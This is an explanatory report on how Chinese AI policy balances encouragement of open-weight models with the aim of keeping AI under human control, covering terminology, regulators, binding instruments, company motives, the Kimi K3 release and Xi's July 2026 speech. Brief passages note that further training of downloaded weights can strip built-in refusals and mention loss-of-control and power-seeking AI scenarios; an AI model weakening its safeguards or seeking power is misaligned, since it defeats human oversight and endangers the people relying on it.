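# Open-weight AI and human control in Chinese AI governance

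## What are open weights and human control, and who governs AI in China?

Open-weight AI models can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone on their own computers. The Chinese government encourages companies to release them, and it also insists that AI must always remain under human control. These aims can conflict because a company cannot recall a model after publishing it. The copies are on other people's machines, and nobody keeps a list of where they are.

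Chinese officials tend to endorse open-source AI and human control together. When the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on advanced AI in October 2026, its spokesperson said they would keep AI under human control while encouraging open-source development (Global Times, *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). Graham Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims. To follow the argument, a reader needs to know what "open" covers, what "control" covers (much more in Chinese than in English), and which official documents companies have to obey.

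### From closed models to open source

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it responds to an input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Caroline Meinhardt, Sabina Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the ways of releasing a model as a gradient. At the closed end, nobody outside the developer's organisation can use the model. The next step is paid online access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a request to the developer's servers and gets an answer, but the weights stay on those servers. An open-weight release puts the weights online for download.

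Many researchers favour a stricter definition of full open source, which also requires releasing the training data and the code that produced the model. Few developers release both. Meinhardt and colleagues list open weights, architecture and code, but no training data, for four prominent Chinese model families: Alibaba's Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5.

Harsh Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that open weights do not always come with unlimited rights. The licence for Kimi K2 requires attribution from commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. DeepSeek-R1 carries the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Either licence gives the developer grounds to sue if someone breaks its terms, but no technical means of stopping them.

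Chinese documents rarely draw these distinctions. They usually use the term *kaiyuan* (开源), "open source". Webster traces the official phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 national AI plan, written before large language models existed. The phrase then meant sharing software and technical advances in general. It now refers to open weights but also keeps its broader meaning, so an official who praises *kaiyuan* does not necessarily endorse releasing every powerful model.

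Companies also move back and forth along the gradient. Earlier in 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then published weights for its "Max" models again with Qwen 3.8. Luz Ding and Mark Anderson reported in Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that by November Alibaba had unveiled a newer flagship model without publishing its weights.

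The practical difference lies in who holds the off switch. An API customer needs the developer's servers for every single answer. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, close an account, or change and withdraw the model overnight. Someone who has downloaded the weights can:

- run the model without the developer's knowledge, and keep all data on their own machines;
- train it further for new tasks, which can also weaken the refusals that the developer built in;
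- keep using an old version after the developer has replaced it;
- pass copies to others.

Ding and Anderson note that hackers like open-weight systems for these reasons: they can run them locally and configure the settings.

Hardware limits who can run open-weight models themselves. Webster estimates that running the most capable models at full capacity costs millions of dollars, so many users rely on a cloud company that hosts a copy. The host, rather than the original developer, can then cut off their access. This arrangement also makes it hard to see how widely a model has spread. Download counts and traffic on particular platforms give a partial indication, but Meinhardt and colleagues found no central source with complete data.

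### Four meanings of control

The Chinese word for "controllable" is *kekong* (可控), and it most often appears in the formula *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "safe and controllable". *Anquan* means both safety and security, so translators have to pick one. The English title of GB/T 36630 (2018), a national standard for information technology products, uses "security". A government expert committee issued AI governance principles in 2019, and the English text on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) uses "safety". Someone reading only the English might take these for separate policies.

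"Human control" is harder to define than "open weights". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum: Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean a person being in charge of a machine, or a developer's control over its own product. These uses fall into roughly four senses.

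The first is that a person can stop or correct the system. The Ministry of Science and Technology (2021) published ethical norms that include *kekong kexin* (可控可信), "controllable and trustworthy", among six basic requirements. Under the norms, people may decline an AI service, leave an interaction or halt a system at any time. The opposite is *shikong* (失控), "loss of control", the term Xi Jinping applied to AI in his July 2026 speech. *Shikong* covers everything from a misbehaving agent to a system that threatens human survival.

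The second sense concerns the developer's ability to govern how others use the model. This is clearer in the design of rules than in slogans. For example, the export proposal of October 2026 would restrict transfers of the most advanced models' weights but exempt certain API services. The Straits Times, in *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, reported that licensing would be easier where the Chinese provider owns the overseas servers.

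The third sense is that the state can supervise AI. The Chinese term is *jianguan* (监管), "supervision" or "regulation". In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, held a study session on AI development and *jianguan*, where Xi called for a firm grip on the initiative in both development and governance, according to the official Chinese account (2025). In practice, supervision has mostly meant supervision of content. Developers must keep politically sensitive material out of training data and filter what their models produce, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) that California's law makes companies plan for an AI system that exceeds human control, while Chinese rules concentrate on information control and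 data protection. That comparison dates from February 2026, and Chinese regulators have been widening their concerns.

The fourth sense is independence from foreign suppliers, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "independent and controllable". Xi asked for AI hardware and software of this kind at the same Politburo session. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* interprets the phrase as a call for independence from foreign suppliers and platforms. The summary accompanying *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also stresses domestic chips and software. The word *kekong* is also used for ordinary technology. GB/T 36630, a 2018 standard, grades how "safe and controllable" desktop computers and office software are.

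Publishing weights affects these four kinds of control differently. The developer immediately loses most of its control over the model. The state keeps its power over services inside China but has little power over a copy running in Brazil. Whoever runs that copy can still switch it off, at least if it behaves as intended. China's dependence on foreign suppliers may even fall, since Chinese companies can build on one another's models. An official can therefore favour both open weights and control without contradiction if he means the fourth kind of control, but not if he means the second.

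Official Chinese statements on controlling AI seldom specify who should have that control. According to Digital Watch's *China pushes AI self-reliance while expanding global cooperation*, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang urged self-reliance, "safe and controllable" development, stronger oversight and human control in a single speech in April 2026. The Foreign Ministry's *Global AI Governance Initiative* lists controllability with safety, reliability and fairness as qualities that countries should improve, but does not specify who should have control.

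### Who makes AI policy

Party and government bodies share the work, and several of them are both at once. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, maps the system with the caveat that outsiders can see its internal politics only dimly. On his account real political power lies with the Party, while ministries and agencies write nearly all the regulations. The main bodies are these:

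- The Party leadership sets the political direction, through the Politburo, its Standing Committee and Party commissions that oversee the ministries.
- The National People's Congress, the legislature, passes statutes and approves five-year plans.
- The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues administrative regulations and the major AI development plans, including those of 2017 and 2025.
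- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) writes and enforces most binding AI rules. It doubles as the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, which Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs.
- TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC, drafts AI safety standards and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, leads the "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan understands that it also coordinates AI policy between ministries, a role the government has never announced.
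- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) co-signs the CAC's AI rules and does much of the technical work on standards and testing.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) advises the leadership on long-term direction and funds major projects. Its expert committees wrote the early AI principles.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers controls on technology exports.
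- The Foreign Ministry leads AI diplomacy, with its Department of Arms Control as coordinator.

The CAC and MOFCOM matter most for open weights. The CAC spent most of the past five years on what it calls "content security", for which it built a system of compulsory registration and testing before release. Sheehan writes that over roughly the last two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have also turned to other risks, including AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the behaviour of agents. MOFCOM becomes involved when technology leaves the country, as weights do when a foreigner downloads them. China has an association of existing organisations rather than a single AI safety institute. The association was launched in 2025, and its own powers remain unclear.

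### Which documents bind companies

China has no comprehensive AI law. General statutes set the basic rules, and the CAC and other agencies have added measures for particular technologies, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains. Scholars have also drafted AI laws, which foreign commentators sometimes mistake for bills, but these drafts have no legal effect. The table ranks official documents by their legal force over a company, strongest first.

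| Instrument | Issuer | Does it bind companies? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Foreign Trade Law; Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Yes | Regulations on technology import and export |
| Departmental rule | CAC, MOFCOM and other ministries | Yes | Generative AI measures of 2023 |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Yes, within its scope | Technical requirements with the prefix GB |
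| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Not by itself | GB/T 36630 |
| Framework or ethical norms | TC260; expert committees | No | AI Safety Governance Framework; norms of 2021 |
| Plan | National People's Congress; State Council | No, though it directs government bodies | Five-year plan for 2026–2030 |
| Speech | Party and state leaders | No | Xi's speech of July 2026 |

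A recommended standard becomes compulsory in practice when a binding rule or contract refers to it, or when a regulator uses it as the criterion for approval. Frameworks and norms lack even this indirect force. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the 2021 ethical norms cover human control but provide neither enforcement nor penalties.

The legislature approved the current five-year plan in March 2026, and it binds government bodies throughout the country, as Yacine Jernite, Liuya Chen and colleagues explain in *China's AI Policies*. Ministries must align fiscal and industrial policy with it, and central funds go first to its priorities. A five-year plan therefore far outranks a TC260 framework inside the government, but it sits low in the table because it gives companies incentives rather than duties.

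A single announcement can also contain both draft and binding rules. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) used Announcement No. 48 to seek comments on its draft export controls and to require exporters to register the listed technologies from that day. In *Revision of the Technology Export Catalogue, Part 1*, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) warns clients to distinguish the two, because the bans and licences are still proposals while the duty to register already applies. Both are based on the Foreign Trade Law and a State Council regulation, as the law firm Akin explains in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

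Documents low in the table can foreshadow ones higher up, which is why companies listen to speeches. According to Sheehan, the risk list in the second edition of TC260's framework is now the roadmap for new technical standards. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, expected stricter pre-release testing to follow Xi's July speech.

They also know that the government does not always need a rule to act. Webster thinks officials could stop a company from publishing weights "through legal or other means". Meinhardt and colleagues cite reports that some DeepSeek executives faced travel restrictions after the firm became famous.

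## Why does the Chinese government encourage open-weight models?

The Chinese government encourages open-weight models mostly through its policy plans, where it cites joint innovation, international influence and help for developing countries. Analysts add reasons that officials state less openly: Chinese companies have less computing power than American ones, domestic chipmakers need models to work with, and state bodies want AI that no supplier can switch off. The companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models' weights, and some have changed their minds about doing so.

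### Open source in the government's plans

Chinese support for open source is older than the country's AI policy. *Two Loops* (Ngor Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, traces it to the early 2000s, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched Red Flag Linux. This government-funded project aimed to replace Microsoft Windows with open-source software, which a foreign company cannot withhold because everyone may copy it.

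The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) made "Open-Source and Open" one of four basic principles. Under that heading, the plan promotes "the concept of open-source sharing" and urges companies, universities and research institutes to innovate jointly, and military and civilian bodies to share research results and resources. Most of this concerns cooperation within China, though the passage ends by encouraging participation in global research. The plan also calls for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", so Chinese AI policy has included both openness and control for almost a decade.

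By August 2025 China had open-weight models that people abroad wanted, and the policy became more specific. The State Council (2025) included a numbered point on a "thriving open-source ecosystem" in its "AI+" plan. Under the plan, officials are to support developer communities, bring models, tools and datasets together, and reward contributors. Universities are to count open-source work towards students' course credits and staff recognition. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Chinese academic organisations operate under state direction, which gives this request some force.

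The 2025 plan also has a far stronger international focus than the 2017 plan. The State Council wants "internationally influential" open-source projects. As part of global cooperation, it also promises to push for "open-source and accessible" AI and to help Global South countries build their capabilities.

Several ministries followed in January 2026 with a plan for factories, MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). Its goal is a "globally leading open-source and open" ecosystem, in CSET's translation. The Ministry of Commerce, which helped issue the plan, proposed the export controls nine months later.

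China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, pledging "extraordinary measures" to support the country's bid to lead in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The plan briefly covers open source, committing the government to "strengthen the open-source ecosystem" at home and speed up the development of open-source technology systems and communities worldwide. A separate passage on regulation calls for "tiered management of technology applications", meaning rules that differ by level, but does not connect this to open source.

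### The OpenAtom Foundation

OpenAtom is the main organisation through which the state supports open-source projects. The newsletter China Policy describes it as a nonprofit that Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and others founded in June 2020 with backing from the industry ministry, MIIT. Xie Shaofeng, who has chaired OpenAtom since March 2026, spent two decades at the ministry and was once its chief engineer.

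The OpenAtom foundation hosts software projects, runs their communities, and sits on the national committees that write standards, but it has no regulatory powers. A state-owned company may hesitate to depend on software that Huawei alone controls, because Huawei could change the terms or neglect the project. The project looks more like shared infrastructure once OpenAtom hosts it. Standards bodies can then write specifications for it, and state-owned companies can buy products that meet them.

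The approach has worked for operating systems. According to China Policy, openEuler, which Huawei and OpenAtom back, accounted for 57.3% of new server operating systems in China in 2025, up from 50.2% a year earlier. It has been harder with AI tools. Most developers build and train models in PyTorch and TensorFlow, which come from Meta and Google. Together these frameworks account for about 64% of usage among Chinese developers, while Baidu's and Huawei's alternatives have around 11% each. Chinese advisers have worried for years that US sanctions could cut off updates to such tools.

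Distribution is a similar weakness for Chinese companies, which reach foreign developers largely through Hugging Face, a US platform that China restricts. Alibaba's alternative, ModelScope, has around 170,000 models, compared with more than two million on Hugging Face. The government still encourages Chinese developers to use foreign platforms, where they gain influence and draw on other people's work.

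### What the state gains

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Sunny Cheung and Wang, 2026) gives the fullest account of the state's motives. The account is an interpretation based on plans, interviews and Chinese scholarship, and no official document sets out the whole strategy.

The reasons start with a shortage of computing power. US export controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, which also spend much less on AI than American ones. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion. A Bank of America estimate from June 2025 put Chinese spending at $98 billion. The four American companies therefore spent between three and a half and almost nine times as much, depending on whose spending is counted in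 China. The gap is larger for single training runs. Luong's figures imply that xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that China has only 5% of America's computing power and is two years behind as a result. This account may not be reliable, because Cheung and Wang cite only a text on GitHub, a site where anyone can post. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), said in January 2026 that the gap with American models may not have narrowed.

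Open weights let many companies build on one expensive training run, because adapting a published model costs a fraction of what it costs to train one. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train a smaller version of Alibaba's Qwen in step-by-step reasoning, and claims the result can outperform OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance turned another Qwen model into a video-captioning tool, which became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. Chinese labs thus avoid repeating one another's work, and they also get free improvements from developers abroad.

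Open-weight models help China use its scarce computing power more efficiently, but they don't increase the supply. Outside developers contribute little to the cost of the next large training run, and foreign competitors can use the published models too. Luong calls it an open question whether China chose openness as a strategy or adopted it out of necessity.

Domestic chipmakers benefit more directly. Nvidia's strength comes partly from CUDA, the software programmers use to get the most out of its chips. A rival such as Huawei has to persuade developers that popular models will run well on its hardware. If a model's weights are public, Huawei's engineers can download it, find out where it runs slowly and tune their software without negotiating with the model's developer. According to the GitHub text, Liang said that Chinese products are quickly eroding CUDA's advantage, although it takes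 four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Those claims are as informal as the 5% figure. They also suggest a limit to how much open weights can help, since better software cannot make up for factories that produce too few chips.

Security is used to argue for open weights as well as against them. A ministry or bank that uses a foreign model through an API sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the model and may lose access at any time. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in China, within reach of regulators, but its owner could still cut off the service. Cheung and Wang take this argument from the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, and conclude that government, financial and military users can run a model entirely offline and train it on classified data only if they have the weights.

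Local governments quickly installed open-weight models. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a report from March 2025 that at least 72 local government agencies had integrated their own versions of DeepSeek's models. But government use is only a limited reason to publish weights, because a ministry could get a private copy under contract. DeepSeek has reportedly installed models on the premises of public-sector clients. Publication is cheaper and simpler, since any agency can take a copy and nobody can withdraw it, but a government that decided to restrict its strongest models could still supply them to its own ministries and army.

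The remaining motive is influence abroad, especially in developing countries. Zhang and Xu call the method "using technology to carry rules". They expect a country that builds its services on a Chinese model to come to accept the technical standards and governance norms attached to it. China also presents itself as the generous power in AI, in contrast to American export controls and closed models. Model access is the main thing it has to offer through WAICO, the international AI organisation it founded in July 2026.

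The influence expected from adoption is more speculative than the adoption itself. A user who has downloaded a model under a permissive licence has few obligations to the developer and can later switch to another model. Users are more likely to become dependent when a Chinese company also provides the servers. Huawei, for instance, sells DeepSeek's models as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa.

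Cheung and Wang add that the US government has had no legal way to stop the spread of published weights. The Biden administration's January 2025 export rule covered the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The US government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. By July 2026, American politicians were discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries.

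### How far Chinese models have spread

Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones on most measures of downloads and reuse during 2025. Alibaba's Qwen passed Meta's Llama in September to become the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. In the same month, 63% of newly published derivatives (models adapted from another model) were Chinese, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen alone by the end of the year. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the basis for its flagship model.

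| Measure | Period | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of downloads on Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Open models, cumulative count | 2022 | 32 | 213 | Luong |
| Open models, cumulative count | 2025 | 337 | 622 | Luong |
| Share of visits to language-model websites | August 2025 | at most 7% | 93% | Luong |

The last row shows why downloads are a poor measure of everyday use. Most people use AI through a website or an app, where American companies were far ahead. Counts of models also depend on the method, and some include every adapted version as a separate model. In July 2025, China's State Council Information Office claimed 1,509 open releases, several times the number in the table, which comes from the research group Epoch AI.

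### Why companies publish weights, and why some hold back

Government help for open models has mostly been indirect, through education, research funding and computing infrastructure, although some local governments now fund open-source AI projects. The state did not create the industry by ordering companies to publish their models. DeepSeek, for example, began inside a private hedge fund and had little or no direct state support, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government symposium only after its V3 model attracted wide attention.

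Zhipu illustrates the commercial reasoning. The company kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the leadership's mind. Zhipu saw that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API and partnerships. Trust also mattered. "People just don't accept your API," Li said. American customers who would never send data to a Chinese company's servers might still download its model and run it themselves.

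Companies have different commercial reasons for releasing open models. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider, so a developer who starts with a free Qwen model may later rent Alibaba's servers to run it. DeepSeek and Zhipu have no large cloud business and work with clients on other companies' infrastructure. A popular open model also attracts engineers and investors to start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Competition pushes reluctant firms to release open models too. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of Ernie 4.5.

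It is unclear how much money developers can make from open-weight models. The developer pays for training, but anyone with enough hardware can host the model and compete for the same customers. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, though it publishes smaller specialised ones.

Alibaba has wavered between open and closed releases. It published most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max, its largest model at the time, behind an API. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which the technical team wanted to publish the weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, Zhou Jingren. Alibaba also kept the best Qwen 3.6 model closed, then reversed course with Qwen 3.8.

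These reversals came before the government proposed any export controls, so a company can decide to close its best model for commercial reasons alone. They also mean that companies' interests can differ from the state's. Officials who want Chinese models to spread abroad benefit from every download, while Alibaba benefits only if some of those users eventually pay.

### The release of Kimi K3

All these motives were easier to reconcile with security when Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by many months. That lag had shrunk by the summer of 2026. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post on 8 July that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had become the first Chinese language model to rank among the top three worldwide on leading benchmarks. Anthropic had restricted access to its Mythos model that spring because it could find and exploit security flaws. Mark Witzke of the University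 of California San Diego told Shen that China might reason the same way about its own models, especially about releasing them openly, once they became as dangerous. Reuters reported on 7 July that the Ministry of Commerce had already called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a prominent leaderboard for frontend coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). According to The Wire China, this was a first for a Chinese model. The result worried people who had assumed that open models would always lag behind, although a ranking for one kind of programming doesn't show that K3 is the best model overall.

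On 17 July Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about how AI was advancing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that day that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of a model as capable as Moonshot's. Moonshot had announced that it would release the weights, so the authorities had time to object. It uploaded them on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

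A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing such models changes little, because most people lack the hardware to run them on a scale that could threaten China's security, and the United States, which has the hardware, already has stronger models. The engineer is partly right about hardware. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. But a criminal group can rent servers, and it can do harm without operating on a national scale. Zhipu also has a commercial interest in publishing.

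Chinese legal scholars had meanwhile been proposing a compromise: companies would publish ordinary models freely but submit the most capable ones to a security review. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the idea to a general audience.

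## What do Chinese leaders mean by keeping AI under human control?

Chinese leaders use "human control" to mean both keeping people able to stop and correct AI systems and preventing people from misusing them. The phrase has appeared in official texts since at least 2021, and Xi Jinping used it in July 2026 in a speech that also encouraged open source. Neither Xi nor the earlier texts explain what should happen when openness makes control harder. Some observers therefore took his speech as an endorsement of open weights, others as a warning about rogue AI, and others as a sign that the government had not yet decided.

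### From controllable systems to human control

The wording developed over seven years, and four texts show the main steps. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019) and CSET provide translations of the first two. The Chinese government published English versions of the other two.

| Date | Text and issuer | Wording on control | Who should act |
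|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Governance principles, national expert committee on AI governance | Systems should improve "transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability" | "Various parties related to AI development" |
| September 2021 | Ethical norms, same committee | "Ensure that AI is always under human control" | People and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI |
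| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, Chinese government | "Ensure that AI always remains under human control" | "R&D entities" |
| July 2026 | Speech at the World AI Conference, Xi Jinping | "Ensure that AI is always under human control" | "We", following an appeal to all countries |

The 2019 principles do not mention human control. AI and policy specialists from universities and research institutes wrote them, according to China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. The principles treat controllability, much like reliability, as a quality of a system that developers should improve over time. They also call for research into the risks of more advanced AI, but do not name loss of control as one of them.

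The committee's 2021 norms give humans "fully autonomous decision-making rights" and the right to halt an AI system. Humans also remain ultimately responsible, so a company cannot blame its software for the outcome. The norms apply to officials who write AI policy as well as to developers and users. It is unclear how people could use the right to halt a system that affects them if someone else is running it from a copy of an open-weight model.

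Chinese diplomats then took up the phrase. Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, stressed human control of AI at a Security Council briefing in July 2023, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023). Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative that October at a forum on the Belt and Road, his programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad. Within a week, Zhang asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document. The initiative is an appeal to other countries and does not bind companies.

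The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes developers responsible for keeping AI under human control and for building technologies that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". It also calls on countries to "make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms". A developer that publishes its weights would struggle to keep its AI under control and traceable.

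The ministry discusses open source and human control in separate passages and does not connect them. It raises open source when discussing every country's equal right to develop AI, shortly before it condemns technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a common Chinese description of American sanctions. It therefore treats open source mainly as a question of access. Human control appears in a passage about risk, which also proposes tests based on risk levels and "tiered and category-based management". Such a system could reserve open release for less dangerous models, but the ministry does not propose this.

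### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi had become more vocal about AI risks in the year or so before the speech. China Policy's *Politburo studies AI developments* records that in April 2025 he asked for systems of technical monitoring, risk assessment and emergency response. In January 2026 he raised loss of control at another Politburo session, on future technologies. On 8 July he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes a change in his tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

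Nine days later, Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In his speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he urged countries to be open and innovative, keep AI secure and controllable, respect different civilisations, and cooperate on global governance.

Under the first point, Xi urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", then moved on to industry and practical uses of AI. He used the same Chinese phrase as the 2017 plan, *kaiyuan kaifang* (开源开放), and never mentioned models or weights. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 the day before, so many listeners must have thought of open-weight models, but Xi promised nothing about them.

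In the second point, Xi called AI a potential "trusted tool for humanity" and asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control". His concerns include people who misuse AI as well as systems that escape human control. Most of these measures are for governments to organise, and published weights would make monitoring in particular harder.

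Xi ended the same point by complaining about countries that overstretch the concept of national security in AI, presumably a criticism of American export controls. The complaint became awkward three months later, when China's Ministry of Commerce proposed controls on Chinese AI.

In the English text of the speech, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security". The Chinese phrase is *fazhan he anquan bingzhong* (发展和安全并重), "equal emphasis on development and security", a long-standing doctrine that is lost in the English version. Xi added that AI should be like a horse that runs both fast and steadily.

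The translation also weakens Xi's closing call to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In Chinese, he said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly these measures must improve. He similarly said that regulation must become more precise as AI advances. This is the closest he came to a rule for tightening control as models become more capable, but he did not specify a level of capability that should trigger any action.

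*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's condensed account of the speech, keeps the lines on open source and human control but omits the one on loss of control, which most interested AI safety researchers. The omission probably means little, because the ministry cut other passages too and official outlets published the full speech.

### Competing readings of the speech

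Trivium China's *Regulating open source* (2026) reported that the open-source line attracted the most attention, and took it to mean that China would not abandon open source. Moonshot gave this reading some support when it uploaded K3's weights ten days after the speech. In August, the Party newspaper People's Daily used K3 to illustrate Xi's first point in *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026). It then praised human control under his second point, without suggesting any conflict between the two.

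Xi endorsed open source, but only in general terms. His second point gives officials just as much authority to restrict a dangerous release. Schaefer agreed that China was not ready to give up open source but expected stricter rules on what Chinese companies could release. The export controls proposed in October went in the direction she predicted.

Webster argues that the government is still undecided and that one line did not settle the matter. The text is consistent with his reading, since Xi ranked neither openness nor security above the other. But it is also consistent with another reading, that leaders may see no serious conflict between them, which is how People's Daily presents the policy.

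A speech by Premier Li Qiang at the same conference in 2025 also supports Webster's view. SpaceDaily reported Li as saying that finding a balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society". China's second-ranking leader had thus publicly acknowledged that the question was open. Officials had nevertheless made decisions about particular models, and Webster infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that they considered the risks acceptable.

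Webster credits Sheehan with observing that "control" means more than preventing an AI system from going rogue, and Xi's reference to malicious use supports this. It is harder to tell from the speech whether "human control" also includes control by the Communist Party. The word "controllable" can refer to political control, but in that passage Xi spoke of *renlei kongzhi* (人类控制), which means control by humans or humankind, and did not mention the Party or censorship.

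The case for the Party's role is stronger in practice. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the conference in which people close to Chinese regulators said that "safety" in their work meant security and control of information. Xi seems to see AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet, according to the introduction to CSET's *Strengthen the Long-Term Mechanism for Online Ecosystem Governance* (2025), a translated account of a Politburo session.

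Some of this control can survive the release of a model's weights. The Jamestown Foundation cites tests in which leading Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang or Taiwan, or repeated official positions. If developers train this behavior into a model, it remains in the downloaded weights, at least until someone retrains the model. The Party can therefore influence the answers users abroad get from a model, even though it cannot supervise those users.

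AI safety advocates paid more attention to the end of the speech. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the ending as a warning that AI could escape human control. MIRI is an American group that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival. One leading safety researcher joked to Paul Triolo, a co-author of the conference report, that Xi's safety remarks "could have been written by me".

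Arcesati writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. Chinese regulators were already familiar with the term, and their 2024 safety framework included a scenario of AI seeking power. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, and Arcesati thinks "inherent" may refer to flaws in how models are designed.

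She still doubts that Chinese leaders share the safety researchers' main worry, that a powerful AI system might pursue goals its makers never intended. The day before the speech, the Party's leading theoretical journal published an essay that treated human control as preserving people's judgement and power. That concern would apply even to an AI system that works perfectly, if people relied on it too much.

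Graylin found that the risk of losing control of AI was also largely absent from Chinese companies' priorities, although some safety institutions were paying more attention to it. But Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Chinese leaders used to leave AI safety to the end of their remarks but gave it more prominence once Chinese models approached the frontier. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic, and whether action will follow.

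### Equal emphasis on development and security

Webster traces the doctrine behind Xi's speech to 2014, long before the debate about open weights, when Xi declared that "development is the foundation of security, and security is a precondition of development". On this view, a country needs economic and technological strength to protect itself, and it needs stability to grow. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, China asks all countries to put equal emphasis on development and security. China's binding rules for generative AI commit the state to doing so, but a company cannot tell from that principle alone whether it may publish a model.

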